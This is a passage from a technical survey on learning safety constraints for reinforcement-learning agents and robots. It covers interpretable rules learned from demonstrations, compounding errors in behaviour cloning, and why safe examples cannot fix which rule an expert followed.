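Saunders and colleagues had already made the supervision side's main argument against handwritten rules, which is that a hand-coded program does not scale to complex settings where accidents are diverse. Nikonova and colleagues largely agree. They find writing rules by hand cumbersome and expect complex settings to need learned rules. In a short test on the road-crossing game, a simple classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe states worked about as well as the handwritten rules.

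Written rules also need something to locate the objects they mention. In the Atari experiments, a software package extracted the objects' positions from the game. A real car would have to find pedestrians in camera images, probably with a neural network, and the rule "don't hit pedestrians" would not protect a pedestrian the network missed.

### Why a Blocker is hard to inspect

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker avoids the need to write rules, but it is a neural network. For Road Runner, it turns a colour image of 105 by 80 pixels (25,200 numbers) into a score, using four layers of filters and two further layers. Anyone can print out the weights, but no single weight represents "the coyote is near". Even after watching videos of the Blocker's failure, the researchers could only presume that the runner's unusual position had caused it.

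This matters because different rules can fit the same training data. Suppose that in every frame the supervisor blocked, the coyote was close and the runner was in the middle of the road. A network could have learned to block whenever the coyote is close, or only when the runner is also in the middle of the road. Both rules would get a perfect score on test frames from the same period of play. They differ only when the coyote is close and the runner is elsewhere, and by then the runner is already in danger. A person who could read the second rule would see the gap beforehand. The neural cost functions that other researchers have trained on demonstrations or labels have the same weakness.

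Several groups have therefore tried to learn rules from people or trained agents, but in a form that people can read.

### From demonstrations to a formula

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses recordings of safe behaviour only. Its one-class tree learns the boundaries of the states and actions that the expert demonstrated, whereas an ordinary decision tree learns to separate two or more classes. For each feature, the algorithm finds the intervals in which the demonstrated values cluster. It then splits the data on the feature that separates these intervals best and repeats the process within each part.

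Their example is a square area with coordinates from 0 to 1. Experts travel from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) around a forbidden region, first to the right and then up. The tree summarises their routes as two boxes:

| First test | Second test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ between 0.1 and 0.7 | $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3 | allowed |
| $x$ between 0.7 and 0.9 | $y$ between 0.1 and 0.9 | allowed |
| anything else | – | forbidden |

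The next step turns the tree into a logical formula that lists every way of being outside both boxes. There are six, such as "$x$ is below 0.1". An RL agent then trains with a cost of 1 whenever the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The algorithm counts how often the agent breaks each part of the formula and deletes the parts it seldom breaks. In the example, one part survives:

$$0.1 < x < 0.7 \;\wedge\; y > 0.3$$

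In words, the agent must not go above 0.3 until it has moved far enough to the right. The deletions follow the same reasoning as other constraint inference, but they depend on the task. The agent had no reason to go below $y = 0.1$, so that part was deleted, even though a staircase there could matter for the next task.

Baert and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. The resulting agents came close to the reward and cost of experts trained with the true constraint. A formula learned from recordings of human drivers on German highways led to fewer collisions and road departures than a hand-designed reward did. Deeper trees gave stricter formulas, which tended to lower both cost and reward.

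The theory is weaker than the experiments, and its argument for safety fails. Baert and colleagues build on a result about convex safe sets, in which the straight line between any two safe points is also safe, and they wrongly state that a union of boxes is convex. In their own example, the points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.6), is forbidden.

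The formulas for realistic tasks are also much longer than the example. The one for highway driving contains more than 50 comparisons even after the deletions.

Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, control the length more directly. They train an ordinary decision tree to predict the expert's action and turn each path through it into a rule of the form "if the state meets these conditions, take this action". They keep a rule only if it has enough support (the share of all recorded states to which it applies) and enough confidence (the share of those states in which the expert took the stated action). A safety layer then replaces any action that contradicts a rule.

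In the experiments, each set of demonstrations had 15,000 steps, and the thresholds were 0.005 for support and 0.95 for confidence. If a rule applied to 150 steps and the expert braked in 144 of them, it would have a support of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.96, so the filter would keep it. But the filter would drop a rule about an emergency that took up only 50 steps, however consistently the expert handled it. The filter therefore shortens the rule set by removing rules for rare situations, which may be the ones where safety matters most.

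Müller and colleagues used trained agents as the experts and applied the rules to correct a novice that acted at random. This greatly improved the novice's performance on a pole-balancing task. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the novice sometimes matched the expert but at other times crashed. The expert tried to reach the landing pad even from far away, so the safety rules forced the novice into the same risky manoeuvres without the expert's skill. The rules gave no improvement on a walking robot. The expert had not mastered that task, which Müller and colleagues also thought was too complex for rules alone. They conclude that the rules can guarantee safety only if the demonstrations cover every critical state, and that only the expert can check whether they do.

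### Rules about order and timing

Neither of these methods can express a rule such as "wait until the light turns green", because its truth depends on a sequence of states. Temporal logic adds operators for such rules. $\square\, p$ means that $p$ is true from now on, $\lozenge\, p$ that it will be true at some point, and $p\;\mathcal{U}\;q$ that $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such formulas through the kind of two-player game that Kim and colleagues used for neural constraints. The constraint player is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly swaps or changes their parts. It favours short formulas that reject many of the agent's earlier runs, and gives no credit to a formula that rejects even one demonstration. After the last round, the method keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the expert.

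In two navigation tasks, a simulated robot learned rules from 20 demonstrations among red, green and blue regions. The table compares the true rules with examples of the learned ones, where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the distances to the nearest region of each colour. The last column gives the share of runs that obeyed the learned rule but broke the true one.

| True rule | Learned rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|
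| $\square(R>0.2)\wedge(B>0.25\;\mathcal{U}\;G<0.08)$ | $(\square(R>0.205)\wedge B>0.267)\;\mathcal{U}\;G<0.081$ | 1.3% |
| $\lozenge(R<0.06\wedge\lozenge(G<0.05\wedge\lozenge(B<0.04)))$ | $(\lozenge(B<0.041)\;\mathcal{U}\;G<0.049)\;\mathcal{U}\;R<0.061$ | 18.5% |

Under the first pair of rules, the robot must keep away from red, and keep away from blue until it has reached green. The second pair is meant to make it visit red, green and blue in that order. A robot that starts on red obeys the learned rule in this pair without visiting green or blue, because an "until" is satisfied immediately if its right-hand side is already true. This is so even though the learned rule looks like a paraphrase of the true one. The learned rule also counts a distance of 0.0605 as reaching red, while the true rule doesn't.

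With the learned formulas, violations occurred in 0% of runs when wiping a surface and 11.2% when inserting a peg. Across all four tasks, policies that obeyed the learned formulas earned 69% to 97% of the expert's reward. When the researchers trained new policies to insert the peg into holes tilted much further than those in the demonstrations, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy training, which can accept some violations in exchange for reward, and partly to a strict measure that counts a run as a violation if it breaks the rule for even one step. The learned formulas still transferred better to new settings than the constraints from neural methods, which had violation rates above 85%.

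### Trees learned from preferences

Fast-jet pilots recognise good flying but can't always explain what makes it good. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) therefore uses comparisons between pairs of simulated flights to learn a reward tree.

The algorithm first gives each flight a score that fits the comparisons. It then builds a tree of tests on individual moments, such as "is the altitude below 50?", choosing the tests that leave the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. The reward at each leaf, or end point of the tree, is the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. If a leaf holds three moments from a flight that scored −1 and one from a flight that scored −5, its reward is −2. An RL agent trains on these rewards and produces new flights to compare,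 and the algorithm then rebuilds the tree from scratch.

The trees had around 20 leaves, and agents trained with them flew slightly worse than agents trained with neural reward models. On a scale where 0 means flying as well as an agent trained on the true reward and 1 means flying at random, the median results on three tasks were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for the trees and 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for the neural models. The evaluator was a program rather than a pilot, and performance held up until about 20% of its answers were wrong.

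Bewley and colleagues examined a tree with 17 leaves for a task in which the jet had to chase another aircraft. The tree had learned the most important safety rule, a severe penalty below an altitude of 50, and the trained agent broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree had not learned that the ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, since the lowest distance in any of its tests was 43.3.

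The tree also let them trace mistakes to their source. One leaf gave a high reward for being very far from the other aircraft, based on a single moment in one otherwise good flight. A neural reward model could make the same mistake, but finding the cause would be much harder.

### Extracting rules from a trained policy

Another option is to train a neural policy first and summarise it in rules afterwards. This does not reduce the policy's performance, but the summary may be inaccurate. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) did this for an agent that had to cross a small grid with lava in it. They recorded its moves and the contents of the six squares in front of it over 1,500 episodes, then fitted short rules to predict whether it would turn and in which direction. The predictions were right 80% to 84% of the time.

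The rule "turn if there is lava ahead" matched the agent's behaviour in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, the agent stepped into the lava, so someone who read only the rule would wrongly conclude that the agent always avoided it. A perfectly faithful summary would have to include the circumstances in which the agent walks into lava, and would probably be longer. The rule would still be safer than the policy it describes, and McCarthy and colleagues suggest imposing such rules on the agent as constraints.

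*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, July 2026) extends rule extraction to continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. Ordinary decision trees test one feature at a time, so they need many tests to approximate a diagonal boundary. ORCAID tests weighted sums of features and puts a simple linear formula in each leaf. It then merges neighbouring leaves that can share a formula.

In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, ORCAID reduced the neural policy to two rules. One sets the acceleration to $0.8x+0.4$ and the other to $0.6x-0.5v-0.9$, where $x$ is the rescaled position and $v$ the rescaled velocity. Three inequalities in $x$ and $v$ determine which rule applies. The two rules performed as well as the original policy. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID generally matched the original policies more closely than other extraction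 methods did, and with smaller models. Even when the extracted rules produced nearly the same actions as the original policy, they could still perform differently, because errors built up as the rules led the system into different states.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate how understandable the rules were, and left a survey of people for future work. On a scale from 1 to 5, ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 for Mountain Car, compared with 2.1 for an ordinary decision tree. For the two most complex robots, they averaged 2.6, slightly below the ordinary trees.

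### Can people check the rules?

None of these learning methods came with a test of whether people understood the rules. This is common in the field. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as understandable to humans, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

They then ran their own test. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a rule in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. Winning required keeping the blue team safe and getting the flag home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some plans that obeyed it would lose, or no plan could obey it.

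On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve rules, and they usually approved even those that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the worst kind of error for a safety check.

Presenting the rule as indented English or as a decision tree didn't significantly improve accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped modestly. People were almost as confident when wrong as when right. The rules in the study had 17 to 49 symbols, making them shorter than the highway formula that Baert and colleagues learned.

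Better notation may help trained readers. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) includes a small study in which people read a hierarchical form of temporal logic faster and more accurately than the standard form. But all the participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the analysis left out those who scored poorly. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether a typical user could find a dangerous gap in a set of rules.

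### A readable rule can still be wrong

A reader who fully understands a rule knows what it permits and forbids, but not whether it is correct in new states. That depends on the demonstrations and the learning method. Baert and colleagues tested this by applying formulas learned on one task to another. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for their simplest robot.

| Task the formula came from | Used for reaching a goal | Used for pushing a box |
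|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 |
| Pushing a box | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 |

The hazards worked the same way in both tasks and the formulas were equally explicit, but the formula from the goal task was too lenient for pushing a box and doubled the cost. The formula from the box task was so strict that the robot earned almost no reward when it had to reach a goal. Transfer between robots on the goal task worked better, though it still raised the cost.

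The highway formula has a similar problem. One part forbids speeds below 20.67 metres per second (about 74 km/h), presumably because the recorded drivers seldom went slower. Another forbids getting closer than 18.83 metres to the car in front. A car in a traffic jam can't obey both. Baert and colleagues identified a different questionable rule, which pushes the car towards the left or middle lane.

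Readability helps here because an engineer can delete the minimum speed before the car encounters a traffic jam. A neural cost function trained on the same recordings might penalise slow driving just as heavily, and nobody would know until they tested it in slow traffic. But the engineer has to think of traffic jams while reading the formula, just as the author of a handwritten rule has to while writing it.

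## Does a copied policy stay safe after it leaves the demonstrated states?

A cloned policy is unreliable in situations that nobody recorded, and its own small mistakes can lead it into them. This problem appeared in one of the earliest self-driving vehicles, a van steered by ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1988. ALVINN learned from human driving. A competent driver never strays far from the proper path, so the recordings didn't show which way or how hard to steer if the van drifted towards the verge.

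### How small mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical limit on the damage. Suppose that, in the states the expert visits, a clone picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step. A run lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, it visits only states that the expert would have visited, so its chance of disagreeing at some point is at most $\epsilon T$. After that it may be in unfamiliar states, where nothing limits its mistakes, and all $T$ steps might cost 1. Therefore

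$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \epsilon T \times T = \epsilon T^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 100$, the limit on the extra cost is 1. If each mistake affected only one step, the extra cost would be only $\epsilon T = 0.01$.

The worst case can occur. An average error rate of 0.0001 over 100 steps could come from a 1% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one later. If that mistake traps the robot in a corridor, all 100 steps are lost, so the expected number of lost steps is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the chance of a first mistake is spread evenly over the run, the expected number is about 0.5.

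This way of counting suits a delay better than a catastrophe, since a fall down the stairs is equally bad at step 5 and at step 95. If a fall counts as a total loss of 1 and the expert never falls, the clone's chance of falling is at most its chance of ever disagreeing with the expert, which is 1% in the example. But the argument requires the clone to match the expert exactly the rest of the time. It can do that when choosing between left and right, but not when choosing a steering angle.

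### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first clone trains on the recording.
2. The clone performs the task. In every state it reaches, the expert notes what they would do there, but the robot carries out the clone's action.
3. A new clone trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones.
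4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designers keep the clone that does best in validation.

If the clone veers away from the wall, the expert's label for that state is "turn back", which fifty clean demonstrations never contained.

The guarantee depends on how often the policy disagrees with the expert in the states it visits *itself*. If that probability is $\epsilon$, the policy's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy whose error on its own states is close to the lowest that any single policy could have achieved across all the training rounds. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

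Suppose a wrong turn takes two steps to correct. Then $u = 2$, and the limit in the example falls from 1 to 0.02. But $u$ has to cover the worst mistake in any state the clone might reach. If the clone can reach the top of the staircase, where no expert can undo a wrong step, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the limit returns to $\epsilon T^2$. So the guarantee is weakest for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

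Collecting the data is also dangerous, because the expert can label a bad state only after the clone has reached it, and the first few clones may make many more mistakes than later ones. DAgger allows the expert to control the robot for part of the time in early rounds, but Ross and colleagues found that giving the clone full control after the first round often works best. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms nobody. On a road, the expert would have to note the correct steering angle while the car headed for a ditch. Takeover-based training, such as HG-DAgger, gathers similar recovery examples but lets the expert prevent the crash.

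### When longer runs do no extra harm

The quadratic limit was long a standard reason to prefer DAgger to plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the difference disappears under a better analysis. The classical analysis counts the steps on which the clone and the expert disagree, while the paper analyses the logarithmic loss that behaviour cloning usually minimises. Added up over a demonstration, this loss measures how probable the expert's whole sequence of choices is under the clone's policy, so keeping it low limits the chance of even one disagreement in a run.

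For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the clone, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward for a run. The length of the run does not appear. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, $R = 1$. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.01$, about 15,000 demonstrations bring the added risk of catastrophe down to 1%, whether the demonstrations and the later runs last a hundred steps or a million. When reward accumulates at every step, $R$ equals $T$, so the limit grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

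Under the same assumptions, DAgger can't improve on this in general, although Foster and colleagues construct particular tasks where it needs far fewer demonstrations.

The dependence on $T$ disappears only if the candidate policies include the expert's exact policy and use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. Learning a separate rule for each step would bring the dependence back. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game and found that the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow on a third task, closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy.

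In these experiments the expert was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, so an exact copy was always possible. A camera-only network cannot reproduce the policy of a human driver who reacts to the sound of a horn. When even the best policy the clone could learn disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, the classical analysis gives an extra loss of up to about $RT\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which more data cannot remove. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined clones that had less information than their experts. Cloning became much worse as runs got longer, and DAgger degraded less. Together with Foster and colleagues' results, this suggests that the mismatch between expert and clone may cause more of the compounding than a shortage of demonstrations does.

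### Why steering is harder than pressing buttons

A clone can match its expert exactly when the actions are discrete, such as button presses, but almost never when they are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner's error shrinks to $1/n$ after $n$ samples, but the learner never matches the expert exactly. The measure used in the earlier proofs counts such a clone as disagreeing with the expert at every step, so those proofs provide no useful bound.

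What matters then is whether a small deviation shrinks or grows. A simplified version of their argument concerns a machine whose distance from its proper course is $x$. Left alone, the distance grows by half at each step, and the machine either stays on the same side or swaps sides:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.5\,x_t + u_t$$

The expert knows the sign and cancels any deviation at once, so the demonstrations stay at $x = 0$, where both signs look the same. Suppose the clone learns the policy $u_t = -1.5x_t$. This removes a deviation in one step if the sign is plus, but triples it at every step if the sign is minus, so that an error of 1 millimetre becomes 59 metres after ten steps. Doing nothing ($u_t = 0$) still lets the error grow 58-fold over the same ten steps. No smooth, deterministic response to the current position works for both signs.

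Longer demonstrations don't help, since each extra step is one more record of a machine exactly on course. Extra demonstrations help only slowly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are tasks where the machine settles down by itself when left alone, and also under the expert's control, but where the clone's error in use is at least

$$C\,\min\big\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\big\}$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy can change from state to state. A run of 100 steps multiplies the error by about 130, up to the ceiling set by $L$ and $M$. If $\epsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, every 14 extra steps doubles the number of demonstrations needed for the same accuracy.

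This theorem covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse RL without further interaction. It applies to policies that change smoothly with the state, ignore history and are equally random in every state. It also assumes the learner doesn't know how the machine responds to actions, since a learner that did could rule out policies that make the machine unstable. A second theorem, for machines that are unstable when left alone, drops the restrictions on the policy. If the state has enough dimensions, the error can double at each step whatever the policy or algorithm.

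| Result | Growth with run length $T$ in the worst case | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, cloning | $T^2$ | Fixed error rate on the expert's states |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | $uT$ | Expert labels the clone's states |
| Foster and colleagues, cloning | None if total reward is bounded, otherwise $T$ | Exact copy possible, one rule for all steps, deterministic expert |
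| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable machine | $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, simple policy |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable machine | $2^T$, up to a ceiling | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, any policy |

Foster's result and Simchowitz's are compatible because Foster's requires that an exact copy of the demonstrator's policy be learnable, and Simchowitz's describes tasks where it isn't. Simchowitz's result also applies to the worst tasks, not all of them. For example, Foster and colleagues' walking robot had continuous actions, but its errors did not compound.

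One possible fix is to round each action to one of a fixed set of values, so that exact matches are possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially. It is more dependable to have the expert label the states that the clone itself reaches. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of a plasma, that low error on those states limits error growth to a polynomial rate, whereas cloning errors can grow exponentially.

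Testing a clone on expert recordings may not reveal the problem. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their stable but difficult task, the clone's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the machine corrected itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

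### Carrying out actions in chunks

Many robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of those actions before taking a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can stop errors from compounding in a machine that is stable when left alone, because the copied policy makes harmful corrections less often and deviations shrink in between. With long enough chunks, the policy's error in use is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's states, however long the run. The proof also assumes that the chunks come from a policy that would be stable in some simulated version of the machine.

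Robot arms often meet the main condition, because a low-level controller pulls the arm towards whatever position the policy commands. On a difficult simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. But chunking was "disastrous" for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable when left alone.

More recent measurements raise doubts about how often the condition holds, even for arms. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked the resulting deviation. The result was unclear in most states, but in the rest the deviation grew more often than it shrank. On three tasks with human demonstrations, the median deviation grew by 0.9% to 1.7% per step, or 24% to 50% over the 24 steps measured.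 This growth is far milder than the theoretical worst cases, but the guarantee for chunking requires deviations to shrink. When the policy could choose a new action at every step, deviations that had been growing rarely shrank clearly instead. Goyal concludes that designers should train recovery explicitly.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking mainly compensates for policies' limited memory. Human demonstrators rely on memory, for instance of how long they have paused, whereas most policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. In the paper's experiments, this difference mattered more than compounding error. When policies received a long enough history, chunking no longer helped, and the policies that reacted at every step did best. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*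 (2026) reports that a policy can also reduce compounding error without chunks by basing each action on an earlier observation.

Both methods delay the machine's response to anything unexpected. According to Zeng and colleagues, leading systems carry out chunks lasting up to 0.5 to 1 second. A car at 50 km/h could travel 7 to 14 metres in that time before its policy responded to a child running into the road. The delay may be acceptable for a slow robot arm behind a barrier, but near people, chunking needs a separate safety system that can recognise danger by itself and stop the machine in the middle of a chunk.

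### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Zhang and colleagues' other method changes the demonstrations. While the expert performs the task, software adds a random disturbance to each action before the machine carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. The disturbances keep pushing the machine slightly off course, so the recording includes many of the expert's corrections. In ALVINN's van, this method would have made the steering twitch, and the driver would have kept bringing the van back on course.

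The demonstrations must record the actions the expert intended. HalfCheetah clones trained on the disturbed actions instead did very badly. The expert must also complete some runs without noise, because the disturbed runs drift off the ordinary path and cover it poorly. With an even mix of the two, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in use is at most proportional to $T$ times the training error, even for machines that are unstable without control. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances and that the machine and both policies behave smoothly. Simchowitz and colleagues' negative result does not apply because the demonstrations no longer stay exactly on course. Plain random noise is enough because it pushes the machine furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data contain the clearest examples for those directions.

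On HalfCheetah, a single round of data collection with noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to resemble the learner's errors. DAgger and DART could both do worse on a simulated humanoid, partly because half-trained policies produced poor runs for the expert to label.

This method is much safer than DAgger because the learner never controls the machine while the expert is recording, but the disturbances are still a hazard. Larger disturbances worked better, within limits, and one setting in the HalfCheetah tests shifted each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Jerking a steering wheel that hard beside a cyclist would be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Their experts were trained programs that could respond at the next step, while a person needs time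 to notice a disturbance and react.

The same noise could be acceptable on an empty test track, where a car might learn how to return to its lane. But the theorem limits only the average error, so a rare run can still go badly wrong. The examples also cover only the area close to the demonstrated path. A robot that has learned to return to its wall from half a metre away still has no example of what to do at the top of the stairs. Adding noise there would risk the fall that the demonstrations were meant to prevent, and the robot cannot learn from corrections made beside the wall that the expert was avoiding the stairs.

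## Do safe examples determine which rule the expert was following?

Fifty runs along the far wall fit three rules equally well: "keep off the stairs", "stay within half a metre of a wall" and "never cross the rug". A robot could therefore copy its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong rule, and more recordings of the same kind would not help.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the room has 40 squares and the expert's runs cover 25 of them. A rule labels each square as allowed or forbidden. The demonstrations determine 25 labels and leave 15 open, so $2^{15}$ = 32,768 rules fit the data. For each unvisited square, half of those rules forbid it and half allow it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version, a "no free lunch" theorem. They also prove that experience with earlier learning problems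 doesn't remove the difficulty, because predicting the next problem from past ones is itself a learning problem.

They apply the point to AI safety by adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards, they define "saferous" to mean safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe example in the training data is then also saferous. If someone recorded all fifty runs in daylight, the robot may have learned to keep off the stairs, or to keep off the stairs only in daylight. The two rules differ only after dark, when the robot is already on its own.

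Constraint inference narrows the set of possible rules by assuming that the expert was seeking a known reward. The recordings alone show only what is allowed, so the method needs this assumption to infer any prohibition. Even with the assumption, it cannot determine whether squares the expert had no reason to visit, such as a balcony behind the starting point, are prohibited.

Designers can narrow the choice further if they know what form the constraint takes. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CF-KKT, also describe a version for constraints whose formula is known except for a few numbers, which the algorithm infers from the demonstrations. If the hazard is assumed to be a round hole, for instance, the algorithm needs to find only its centre and radius. But if the hole is actually L-shaped, no centre and radius will describe it correctly.

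### How far a preference for simple rules helps

One reply to this argument is that learning algorithms tend to favour simple rules among those that fit the examples, and "keep off the stairs" is simpler than "keep off the stairs in daylight". Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner is shown that 4 goes with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11, and must predict what goes with 0. Most people would guess 0. The formula $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the three examples just as well but gives 9.

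Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, makes this preference for shorter rules exact. Like Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, it considers every possible program, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If adding "in daylight" makes a rule 20 bits longer, the longer rule starts with about a millionth of the shorter rule's weight. However, many other conditions also held throughout training, and the weights of all the rules that include them add up.

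Some evidence suggests that neural networks have a similar bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Nobody yet knows whether this extends to short programs in general, or how much it affects networks trained by the usual methods.

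Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a rule. "Keep off the stairs" is a short rule for a network that already represents stairs, but for one that represents only distances to walls, "stay near a wall" is shorter, and that rule would allow the robot to go down a staircase with a wall beside it. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure simplicity relative to all the information the learner already has. They prove that an ideal learner of this kind predicts almost as well as any rival, unless the rival's program contains extra information about the data.

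This guarantee is weak protection against a catastrophe, because it limits the total prediction error rather than the error at any one step. An extra loss of 20 bits is trivial over a million predictions, but all of it could come from a single prediction, if the learner gave the correct answer a probability of one in a million at the top of the stairs.

The simplest rule that fits the examples is sometimes wrong. Image classifiers have learned to tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking whether an ideal learner would make the same mistake given the same photographs. If it would, a better algorithm can't solve the problem, and the designers have to supply more data or state an assumption they had left out.

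A related reply is that dangerous rules may be rare among those that fit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a bound of this type for systems that make predictions:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000. But $R$ depends on how the predictors are weighted. If all 32,768 rules for the room count equally, half of them allow the robot onto any given unvisited stair, so $R$ is at least one half. For the argument to work, there must be a reason to give those rules much less weight, which again raises the question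 of simplicity.

### Learning the point of no return

Even an ideal learner with the right assumptions can't always recover the expert's rule from safe behaviour. Mohamad Qadri and colleagues proved this for inverse constraint learning in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025). Their proof uses two sets of states from control theory. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains those states and all others from which failure is inevitable, such as a car one metre from the tree at full speed.

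A safe expert never enters the failure set or the rest of the tube, since every path from the tube leads to failure. An expert avoiding only the failure set therefore behaves exactly like one avoiding the whole tube, and no amount of safe data can show which rule the expert was following.

The second step of the proof shows which set the algorithm learns. In the first round, inverse constraint learning trains a policy with no constraint and then a classifier that separates its states from the expert's. Let $\rho_0(s)$ be how often the unconstrained policy visits state $s$, and $\rho_E(s)$ how often the expert does. The best possible classifier gives each state the cost

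$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

The proof assumes that both policies keep some randomness, so that the unconstrained policy visits every state at least occasionally and the expert visits every state outside the tube. The cost is therefore infinite at every state inside the tube, where $\rho_E$ is zero, and finite everywhere else.

Real experts don't visit every safe state, and any safe state they miss will look like part of the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of several tasks make the assumption of full coverage more realistic, because together they include more of the safe states.

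Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}$$

An expert who never hits the wall is never closer than 25 metres to it at 20 m/s. A learner trained on the demonstrations therefore learns to stay at least 25 metres away at 20 m/s and 6.25 metres away at 10 m/s, although the expert's only rule was "don't hit the wall".

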